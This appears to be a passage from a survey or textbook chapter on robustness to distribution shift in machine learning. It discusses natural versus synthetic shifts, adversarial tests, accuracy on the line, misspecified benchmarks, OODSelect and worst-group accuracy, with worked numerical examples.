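Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. They call a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody altered existing images to test robustness. The natural shifts included the second ImageNet test set, household objects in unusual scenes, and neighbouring video frames. The synthetic ones included 38 corruptions and several strengths of adversarial attack, in which an algorithm searches for small pixel changes that cause an error.

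Many special training methods did well on the synthetic shifts but gave little or no effective robustness on the second ImageNet test set. Across models, effective robustness on that test set had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Only training on much more data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case on the second ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend.

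Effective robustness on this test set varied little among accurate models, so the synthetic scores had little variation to predict, which may partly explain the low correlations. Taori and colleagues still reached similar conclusions with their other natural shifts, though they note that some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted better than the average of all of them. They found a partial exception in the videos, where the score depends on a model's worst frame among near-identical neighbours. Models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points, so ordinary models were still more accurate on the same frames.

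Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) reply in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that this conclusion depends on which natural shifts one tests. For ImageNet-R, they collected 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They also gathered storefront photographs from Google StreetView to train models on North American shops and test them on French ones. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 with several kinds of artificial data augmentation.

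| Training | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | North American shops | French shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| With artwork styles | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| With AugMix (random mixes of simple edits) | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| With DeepAugment (distortions made by a second network) | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

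AugMix and DeepAugment together cut the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%, almost 11 points lower than with ordinary training. The error on ordinary photographs stayed at 8.0%, so better standard accuracy cannot explain the gain. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, but none helped much on images of French shops. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that these augmentations mainly stop models from relying on texture, which differs between a photograph and an embroidery, whereas French shops differ in architecture and storefront design.

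In the later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues analysed ImageNet-R themselves and confirmed the gain, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points for AugMix combined with DeepAugment. The two groups therefore agree on the main results but differ over how far to generalise from them. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that robustness to an artificial change can carry over to natural shifts that disturb the same image features, but it gives no reason to expect help with other shifts.

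Test sets described as "natural" are also partly constructed. The images in ImageNet-R are unaltered, but Hendrycks and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "origami" and "graffiti", so they determined the mix of styles. ImageNet-A, another natural test set, consists of real photographs that its builders kept because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models slightly better than ResNet-50 gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each point gained on ImageNet. A test set made entirely of real photographs can be as artificial as ImageNet-C in how often each kind of input occurs.

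### Real and artificial weather

Weather allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can both photograph real snow and simulate it. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity, and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table shows how closely the models' scores on the two tests matched.

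| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Performance on simulated snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the two look different to a person. Simulated frost was a better predictor of performance in real fog than simulated fog was, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably show which real conditions it can stand in for.

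Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers need not photograph such conditions, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a similar comparison. That conclusion is too strong. A correlation of 0.759 leaves about 42% of the variation between models unexplained, and a developer who needs a car to work in fog would learn little from the fog simulation. The correlations also compare raw scores, and a generally better model tends to do better on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed this effect by using effective robustness, so the higher figures here do not refute their result. Artificial weather may be good enough for shortlisting models, but a correlation between models does not show how well the chosen model will perform on a foggy road.

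### Do adversarial tests need an attacker?

Adversarial perturbations need a different defence, since they hardly ever arise by accident. In the usual test, an algorithm takes a correctly labelled image x and looks for the change δ that does the most harm:

δ_adv = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the model's loss, and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for example the largest change to any single pixel. The limit ε is usually small enough that people see little or no difference. The score is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the change. ImageNet-C averages over a list of corruptions, whereas this test takes the worst case for each image and then averages over images.

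Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed an attacker would make only imperceptible changes. Many of these papers presented their work as a contribution to security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that a security claim needs a realistic attacker, and they could not find a convincing case in which an attacker has to keep a change imperceptible. In the most common example, subtle alterations to a stop sign make a self-driving car misread it, but anyone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter make noticeable changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers do not mind.

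An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences increase the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence for handwritten digits that had withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed on every image when they altered background pixels with no limit on the size of the change and left the digit readable, so the small ε had covered only a small part of what a real attacker could do.

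Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in the same paper. He argues that ordinary test images rarely match the conditions of use either, and that assuming no attacker is ever present is usually as unrealistic as assuming one always is. The choice between models then depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 3 points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 40 points on attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, the defence is worth using once attacks make up more than 3/(3 + 40), or about 7%, of inputs. In a comparison that the paper reproduces, the threshold was 7.1% for one defence, while another was not the best choice at any attack rate. The dispute is then about the target distribution, which becomes a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. The calculation still assumes that attackers will use the kind of perturbation in the test.

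Adversarial tests are also useful for reasons that involve no attacker. Researchers can usually assume that a tiny change leaves the correct label unchanged, so they can test a model on new inputs without asking anyone to label them. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), adversarial robustness can also give a lower bound on robustness to some common corruptions. If no change within ε makes the model fail on an image, random noise within ε cannot either. The bound does not cover larger changes, though, and by the usual measures even shifting an image by one pixel is a large change. It also holds only if the search for failures finds the worst case. Later researchers showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported, because the original attacks had not searched well enough.

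These arguments justify adversarial tests as a way to study models, and as a security measure when someone can describe the attacker. Without that description, a good score supports only a claim about perturbations within ε.

### What people can still recognise

Another criterion counts a shift, whatever its source, if people still give the right answer, because the image must then contain enough information for a model to do so too. Hendrycks and Dietterich appeal to this criterion when they point out that people easily cope with snow, blur and new Instagram filters. Taori and colleagues used natural test sets whose labels people had carefully checked, and they cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the old and new ImageNet tests. Artificial noise counts under this criterion, and so do adversarial perturbations, at least when people have time to look.

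In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared 19 students with 58 vision models on deliberately strange images. They argue that ImageNet-C's distortions have become too familiar to models, which now train on web images that already contain blur and compression artefacts. They therefore looked for distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The students, tested in a laboratory, saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, completing 11,400 trials in total.

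On mosaics, digital glitches and vertical lines, the best person and the best model did about equally well, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the lines. On stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, the best model did much better than people. Older studies found that people did much better than models on distorted images, but given these results, describing robustness research simply as an attempt to catch up with human vision is out of date.

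The results also weaken the case for using human recognition as the criterion. To check whether the distorted images still contained enough information, Li, Klein and colleagues trained one large model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. An object that people fail to recognise may therefore still be identifiable from the image. If builders kept only what people can recognise, they would exclude cases in which a machine could do better. The limit would also depend on which people they asked and how long those people could look.

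People and models with equal accuracy can still fail on different images. Li, Klein and colleagues measured the overlap with a score that is 1 if two observers err on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors overlap only by chance. The score between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, and the models probably used cues such as the background. This matters if users expect a model to fail only where they would have doubts themselves.

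Human performance is most useful for checking the labels. If people recognise the object, a wrong answer is the model's error. But human performance doesn't help predict which images a model will be given in practice. Li, Klein and colleagues do not expect anyone to photograph mosaics of this kind, and they offer the benchmark as a proxy for unexpected input in general. This assumes that results on the mosaics transfer to other unexpected input, and that assumption needs the same sort of test as the claims about blur and fog.

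### How strong should the shift be?

Any of these shifts can be mild or severe. ImageNet-C averages over its five severities, so a model that declines steadily can get the same score as one that does well at the first three levels and then fails. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) examined severity levels separately in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps and trained small networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits using more than 20 methods. They then picked each method's best models at step 4. The table shows how some of these models did at steps 5 and 6.

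| Training method | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (ordinary training) | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

CAD and Mixup, two methods meant to improve performance on new domains, are almost equal at step 4, with CAD slightly ahead, but by step 6 Mixup leads by more than ten points. The models from ordinary training lose 30 points in a single step. Li, Hong and colleagues compared which parts of the image two models relied on and found that ordinary training favoured small local details. These details predict the digit very well until the noise destroys them, which may explain why accuracy falls suddenly.

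Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.4% at step 4 and 54.8% at step 6. Training on strongly shifted data made models robust to all the milder levels for some kinds of shift, but for others it had little effect at those levels or even reduced accuracy.

A similar pattern appears in images more realistic than noisy digits. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add weather and style changes gradually, for instance from light snowfall to an object buried in snow. They tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 such shifts and found that the models' ranking could change with both the shift and its strength. For each image, they also recorded the failure point, the lowest strength at which a model gives a wrong answer. A company that tests self-driving cars can use the spread of these points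 to see how much snow its system tolerates, which an average over all strengths would not show.

If an artificial shift is strong enough, the object disappears and a wrong answer no longer counts against the model, so Dünkel and colleagues needed a rule for discarding images that had stopped showing their class. A common automatic filter removed 90% of these images, but it also removed 36% of the images that still showed the object. Those included hard cases, so the models' accuracy seemed to fall less than it really did. Dünkel and colleagues' own filter removed 88% of the unusable images and only 12% of the usable ones. The choice of filter affects how severe the test is, much as the choice of selection frequency did for the new ImageNet photographs.

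## Does high accuracy on familiar data show that a model will cope with new data?

A developer who has no photographs of snow, real or artificial, still has held-out images from the training distribution. If the models that do best on those images also do best on new data, the developer can choose between models using the held-out images alone. Recht and colleagues found this pattern, called accuracy on the line, when they recreated the ImageNet test set, and other researchers have since found it on many benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether it shows that better models generally cope better with new data or that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of new data.

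### How regular the pattern is

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from modern neural networks to much older techniques such as nearest-neighbour methods, which label an input according to the most similar training examples. They tested each model on fresh data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted distribution, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

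Miller and colleagues plotted accuracies on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers the same distance as a rise from 50% to about 61%. The table shows how well a straight line fitted the results. An R² of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line.

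| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original test | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | The second ImageNet test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later images, scored by the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
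| iWildCam animal photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, networks stayed on the same line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy under the shift when their size was changed, their training was stopped early or they were trained on as little as 1% of the data. Models usually score lower under the shift, but their ranking stays the same. If this also holds for the shifts a developer expects, the model that does best on the ordinary test is also the best choice for new data.

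### Why a line can appear, and where it breaks

Older theory only limits how far the two accuracies can differ, and doesn't predict a line. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does. There are two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1. An input consists of d numbers scattered around the point μ·y with spread σ. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α rescales the original signal, γ rescales the noise, and Δ is a random direction in which the centre moves by an amount β. Take a linear classifier, which adds up the d numbers with fixed weights and predicts y from the sign of the total. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its accuracies on the old distribution D and the new one D′ satisfy

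|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) − (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc_D)| ≤ (β/γσ)·√(2 log(2/δ)/d)

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, because in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the classifier uses. This leaves a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%, and accuracy of 80% falls to about 72%.

The result depends on the shift Δ being independent of what the classifier has learned. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models picks Δ. It can also break down without an adversary if the shift changes a cue the models rely on.

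In some of the experiments, accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. On CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the pixels, the R² between accuracy on the original and noisy images was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that its values varied together as the images' pixels do.

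Pretrained models can also depart from the linear trend. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from the others on iWildCam but the same one on FMoW. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on it, the models' accuracies on the old and repeated tests were closer together than those of models trained on CIFAR-10. In-distribution accuracy therefore predicts accuracy on new data most reliably among models trained on the same data.

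Some researchers went further and concluded from the lines that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. They reasoned that if models often gained in-distribution accuracy from cues that fail elsewhere, more accurate models should do worse on new data, and the line should slope downwards. Miller and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They say that not all shifts produce a line, and they advise against working only on in-distribution accuracy.

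### Does the shift disturb the unwanted correlation?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, explain the lines differently. They argue that most benchmarks leave the unwanted correlations largely intact, so a model that exploits them does well on both familiar and new data. They call such a benchmark misspecified because researchers use it to test for a weakness it cannot reveal.

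An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives the condition in words. A benchmark is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations with the label are reversed in the new data, or if their signal-to-noise ratio is "sufficiently reduced". The paper argues that such benchmarks do not show a strong positive line.

A case described in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) shows what "sufficiently" means here. Researchers had trained a model to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Suppose a classifier uses two scores, one for the appearance of the lung and one for signs of a tube. Half of the patients have a collapsed lung. Each score varies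 independently around +s for them and −s for the others, with a standard deviation of 1, so s measures how informative the score is. If the classifier weights the two scores by w₁ and w₂ and adds them up, its accuracy is

Φ( (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²) )

At the training hospital, both scores have s = 1. A model that uses only the lung is right 84.1% of the time, and a model that weights both scores equally is right 92.1% of the time. At a new hospital the lung is as informative as before, but the tube may not be:

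| Strength of the tube signal (s₂) at the new hospital | Lung only | Lung and tube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 (no information) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The combined model becomes the less accurate of the two only below the break-even point of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At 0.7, the correlation has clearly weakened and the combined model loses 3.6 points, but it is still more accurate than the other model. A benchmark built from that hospital would show the combined model winning on both tests and would reward reliance on the tube.

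This would also help explain Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding, with DomainBed, that special training methods hardly beat ordinary training. Methods that discard unstable cues gain nothing by doing so if those cues still help in the test domain.

### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives correlations between the two accuracies for several of these datasets. The table shows how the condition applies to them and to two other cases.

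| Benchmark and test domain | In-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colours reversed | Standard methods do well on the other domains and poorly here | Yes, by construction |
| PACS, sketches | Correlation of 0.81 | No |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | Correlation of 0.89 | No |
| Chest X-rays, a new hospital system | Correlation of 0.85 | No |
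| CivilComments, one demographic domain | Correlation of 0.98 | No |
| Camelyon17, new hospitals | No clear trend in one set of models, a positive one in another | Unclear |

The Colored MNIST entry uses the version described in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022). Colour is correlated with the label in two domains, at strengths of 90% and 80%, and the correlation is reversed in a third. Adding another domain with a reversed correlation to the training data brings the worst result much closer to the others. The result therefore depends on the training domains as well as the test domain.

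Waterbirds also breaks the link between bird and background by design. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls such changes "correlation shift" and contrasts them with "diversity shift", which had received most of the research effort and dominates many older datasets.

If a benchmark meets the condition, the line disappears, so a strong line shows that the benchmark doesn't meet it. Pixel noise can also remove the line, so its absence doesn't show that the condition holds. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features can even make the correlation negative. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise preferring benchmarks without a line, but anyone who follows this advice still has to find out why the line is missing.

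A spurious correlation may also be hard for a method to remove. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) distinguishes datasets such as Colored MNIST, whose unwanted signal is simple and changes a lot, from benchmarks like DomainBed, whose changes are subtle and spread over many features. In one experiment on coloured digits, ordinary training on 500 images reached 69.0% accuracy under the shift, against 82.0% for a model trained on grey versions. With 2,000 images the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%, so more training data removed most of the gap even though the model could still have used the colours.

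Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to know how accurate a model will be at a certain hospital needs X-rays from that hospital, whether or not models' accuracies on familiar and new data fall on a line. Someone who wants to claim that the model ignores chest tubes needs X-rays in which the tube is a misleading clue to the diagnosis. If benchmark builders keep only datasets without a line, they run into the same selection problem as WILDS, which only includes datasets where performance drops.

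### Looking for failures inside the average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues take benchmarks on which out-of-distribution accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy, and look for parts of the test set where the trend reverses. Their method, OODSelect, starts with 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, all trained on the same domains. It records which out-of-distribution examples each model labels correctly, then looks for a subset of S examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

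There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

The first term is the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples, both on the probit scale. The second term is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the total weight close to S. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues treat a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversed line. The table shows the largest subsets they found at or below this threshold.

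| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a reversed line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (any finding or none) | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
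| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In the chest X-ray task, the models were trained on four datasets and tested on a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.85. It was −0.83 on a selected subset of 50,000 images and about zero on a selected subset of 60,000. On random subsets of the same sizes, it was 0.84 or 0.85.

### Does OODSelect find only what it looks for?

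Anyone who searches 71,433 images for a pattern will find some that show it, so a negative correlation in the selected images would mean little by itself. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to choose the settings and the last 20% to measure the correlation. If the correlation came from accidental errors by the first group of models, it should have disappeared in the last group, but it remained. It was also present, though weaker, when the two groups contained different types of network.

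They also checked whether the method merely picks out difficult images. The most frequently misclassified X-rays usually gave a correlation close to zero. For 7,500 of them, however, the correlation reached −0.44, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect.

These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of particular models. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subset and measured the correlation on the same X-rays, so the experiment does not show how the models would do on new X-rays of the same sort. Testing that would require a description of the subset that also applies to new images.

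So far, the descriptions of the selected sets are weak. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lung was present in 68% of one selected set and 61% of the full set, and the sets also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences are statistically significant, but a hospital could not use them to recognise the affected patients. For photographs, the researchers had models generate descriptions, such as "extreme weather conditions", and found the results inconsistent.

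The size of the subsets can also mislead, because a subset on which the ranking reverses may consist mostly of images on which the models hardly differ. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 images and both get the same 600 right. On another 300, the weaker model gets 150 right and the stronger one 240. On the last 100, the weaker model gets 60 right and the stronger one 30. The stronger model leads overall, by 87% to 81%. If OODSelect drops the middle 300, the weaker model leads on the remaining 700 by 94% to 90%. This reversed subset makes up 70% of the test, although the stronger model does worse on only 10% of the images. The 77% for chest X-rays may likewise contain many images on which the models hardly differ.

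Wrong labels could produce the same pattern without any spurious correlation. In a two-label task, a model is marked correct on a mislabelled image only when it makes a mistake, so the better model scores lower. If 1,000 images all had the wrong label, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 10% and one with 70% would score 30%. The comparison with the most misclassified images does not fully rule this out, because weaker models sometimes match a wrong label by accident, which would rank mislabelled images below those that every model gets wrong.

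Another result is some evidence against that explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on these datasets. The correlations for these models on the OODSelect subsets were positive, ranging from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If mislabelled images dominated the subsets, the more accurate vision-language models should have done worse on them too. The result also suggests that the subsets are difficult for models trained on particular data, but not for every model.

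Vision-language models can still have this problem. The training domains and the subsets may both be out-of-distribution for them, or both may have been in their web training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns in questions about real images and found that even the best of 15 such models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns that were not in the training data, but it lowered the models' overall performance, much as ignoring the tube lowers accuracy at the training hospital.

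OODSelect shows that a strong linear trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, measured over a whole test set, can hide a set of examples on which better models consistently do worse. Such a trend therefore does not rule out harmful correlations. The evidence that spurious correlations cause most of these reversals is weaker. The preprint describes the positive correlation between the two accuracies as "often" an artefact of aggregation, while the abstract of the conference version says more cautiously that it "can be" one.

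The meaning of "spurious" is also disputed. On one view, a correlation is not spurious if it still improves overall accuracy on the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues counter with the example of the association between gender and occupation. Because this association exists in the world, it appears in both training and test data, and using it can improve a model's average accuracy while causing more errors about people who do not fit it.

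### Does success on one shifted test predict success on another?

A model may do better on one shifted test set than its in-distribution accuracy would suggest. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied whether this advantage carries over to other shifts. They trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 128 training examples from one of two datasets and tested the models on seven others.

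Two out-of-distribution scores can rise together merely because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy at several points during training. For each test set d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, and took the difference between actual and predicted accuracy at each point t:

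e_d(t) = acc_d(t) − f_d(acc_ID(t))

This residual resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from one model's training rather than from many finished models. The correlation between the residuals of two test sets is their partial correlation. Suppose that at some point in training the curves predict 75% on test A and 60% on test B, and the model scores 79% and 57%. The residuals are +4 and −3 percentage points. If the signs stay opposite, the partial correlation is negative, and a model that does better than predicted on A tends to do worse than predicted on B.

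Boglioni and colleagues found that the same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and that the relationship was no more consistent in larger models. Raw scores also varied widely. The largest OPT model, trained on the SNLI dataset, scored 96.1% on new SNLI examples and 86.0% on the related dataset MNLI. On PAWS, which contains sentence pairs designed to mislead, it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing.

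These results are partly due to the models, several of which scored close to chance on some test sets. The residuals there are mostly noise, which would hide any relationship. The study also covers only one task and no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and both model families are old by the standards of 2026. Still, a developer who wants to claim general robustness from a single shifted test would need evidence that the advantage carries over to other shifts, and these experiments do not provide it.

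### Tables of records

In tabular data, the relation between input and correct output often changes as well. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets using 86,000 model configurations. They found that conditional shifts, in which P(Y given X) changes, were the most common kind. They also built a testbed, WhyShift, that labels each shift by type. They warn that earlier findings about which algorithms do well may not hold under conditional shifts.

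A likely reason is that a table leaves out much of what determines the outcome. A photograph of a dog usually contains everything a person needs to label it, but a table that records education and occupation may omit local wages, so two people with the same entries may earn very different amounts in different regions. In that case, selecting different columns from the table can't fully fix the model. Developers need labelled data from the new region or a column for the missing factor.

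Many researchers have hoped that models would transfer better if they used only the causes of the outcome, since other correlations seem more likely to change. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, with 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly influence the outcome and compared models trained on these with models trained on all the features. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the training domain and in the new one. Using only causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy from the training domain to the new one.

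These domains resembled a hospital in the chest tube example where the tube signal had weakened to 0.7 or not at all, so the non-causal features were still worth including. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues could reply that the domains did not meet their condition, which is consistent with the results. But the 16 tasks come from ordinary applications with natural divisions, so they are also evidence that shifts bad enough to favour the causal model are less common than the theory's examples suggest.

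This finding is compatible with frequent conditional shifts. If an unrecorded factor changes how education relates to income, both the causal model and the other model lose accuracy, but the better one can still be better.

### What to ask of a test set

A developer who needs to estimate a model's accuracy at a new hospital should test it on data from that hospital or similar ones. The test is needed even when accuracy on the line holds, because in-distribution accuracy can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to how accurate they will be on new data, as the drop on Camelyon17 showed.

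To support a claim that a model does not rely on some cue, developers need to test it on data in which the cue does not predict the label. For the chest tube, the test data should include X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment and X-rays of patients who have a tube but no collapsed lung. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disturb existing correlations without anyone editing the data. Both approaches require someone to identify the cue first. A subset found with OODSelect can suggest a cue, but the developer should then collect new examples with and without that cue and test again.

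Researchers can check a test set against known failures. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores on shifted question-answering tests with shortcuts that earlier research had documented in those models. In the hospital case, a developer could deliberately train one model to rely on the tube and another to ignore it. If the model that relies on the tube scores higher, the test cannot support a claim that the higher-scoring model ignores the tube.

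## What does worst-group accuracy measure, and how does it compare with the average?

To check whether a model relies on chest tubes, a developer can sort X-rays into four groups: collapsed lungs with and without a tube, and other lungs with and without one. The developer can then compare accuracy across the groups, but a benchmark needs a single score to rank models. That score is usually either the average accuracy over all test images or the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, and the two can rank the same models in opposite orders.

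### The worst case over all mixtures

Suppose the test data contain m groups. Group g makes up a share w_g of the data, and the model's error rate in that group is e_g. Then

average error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_m e_m

The shares depend on how somebody collected the test data, and they may be different where people use the model. To see how much harm a change in shares can do, let the new shares be any numbers q₁, …, q_m that are zero or more and add up to 1, and let e_max be the error in the worst group:

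q₁e₁ + … + q_m e_m ≤ (q₁ + … + q_m) · e_max = e_max

The two sides are equal when the worst group has a share of 1, so the highest average error over all mixtures of the groups is the error of the worst group. The pneumonia classifier from the first example has error rates of 8%, 12% and 29% at the three hospitals, so a clinic that receives any mixture of their patients can expect an error rate between 8% and 29%.

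Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this identity to train models. Their uncertainty set, the set of distributions over which they take the worst case, contains every mixture of the named groups. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes that the worst mixture always lies at a corner of this set, which is a single group, so searching the whole set takes no more work than comparing the groups one by one.

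Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on a target distribution in which every example comes from the model's worst group. This distribution can differ between models. If one classifier does worst at hospital C and another at hospital B, their worst-group scores are measured on different patients.

The identity also assumes that the error within each group stays the same and only the shares change. If hospital C buys a new scanner, the 29% may no longer hold. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lets each group's own distribution move within a set distance and takes the worst case over those changes as well as over the groups. The score also covers only the groups that somebody has named.

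### Two models and a small group

Suppose 95% of the test examples belong to a large group and 5% to a small one. Model A is right 96% of the time in the large group and 60% in the small one. Model B scores 92% and 85%. The table shows how their average accuracy changes with the size of the small group.

| Share of the small group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.2% | 91.65% |
| 13.8% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
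| 50% | 78.0% | 88.5% |
| 100% (worst-group accuracy) | 60.0% | 85.0% |

If the small group's share is s, model A's average accuracy is 96 − 36s percent and model B's is 92 − 7s percent. The averages are equal at s = 4/29, or about 13.8%, and B's is higher when the share is larger than that.

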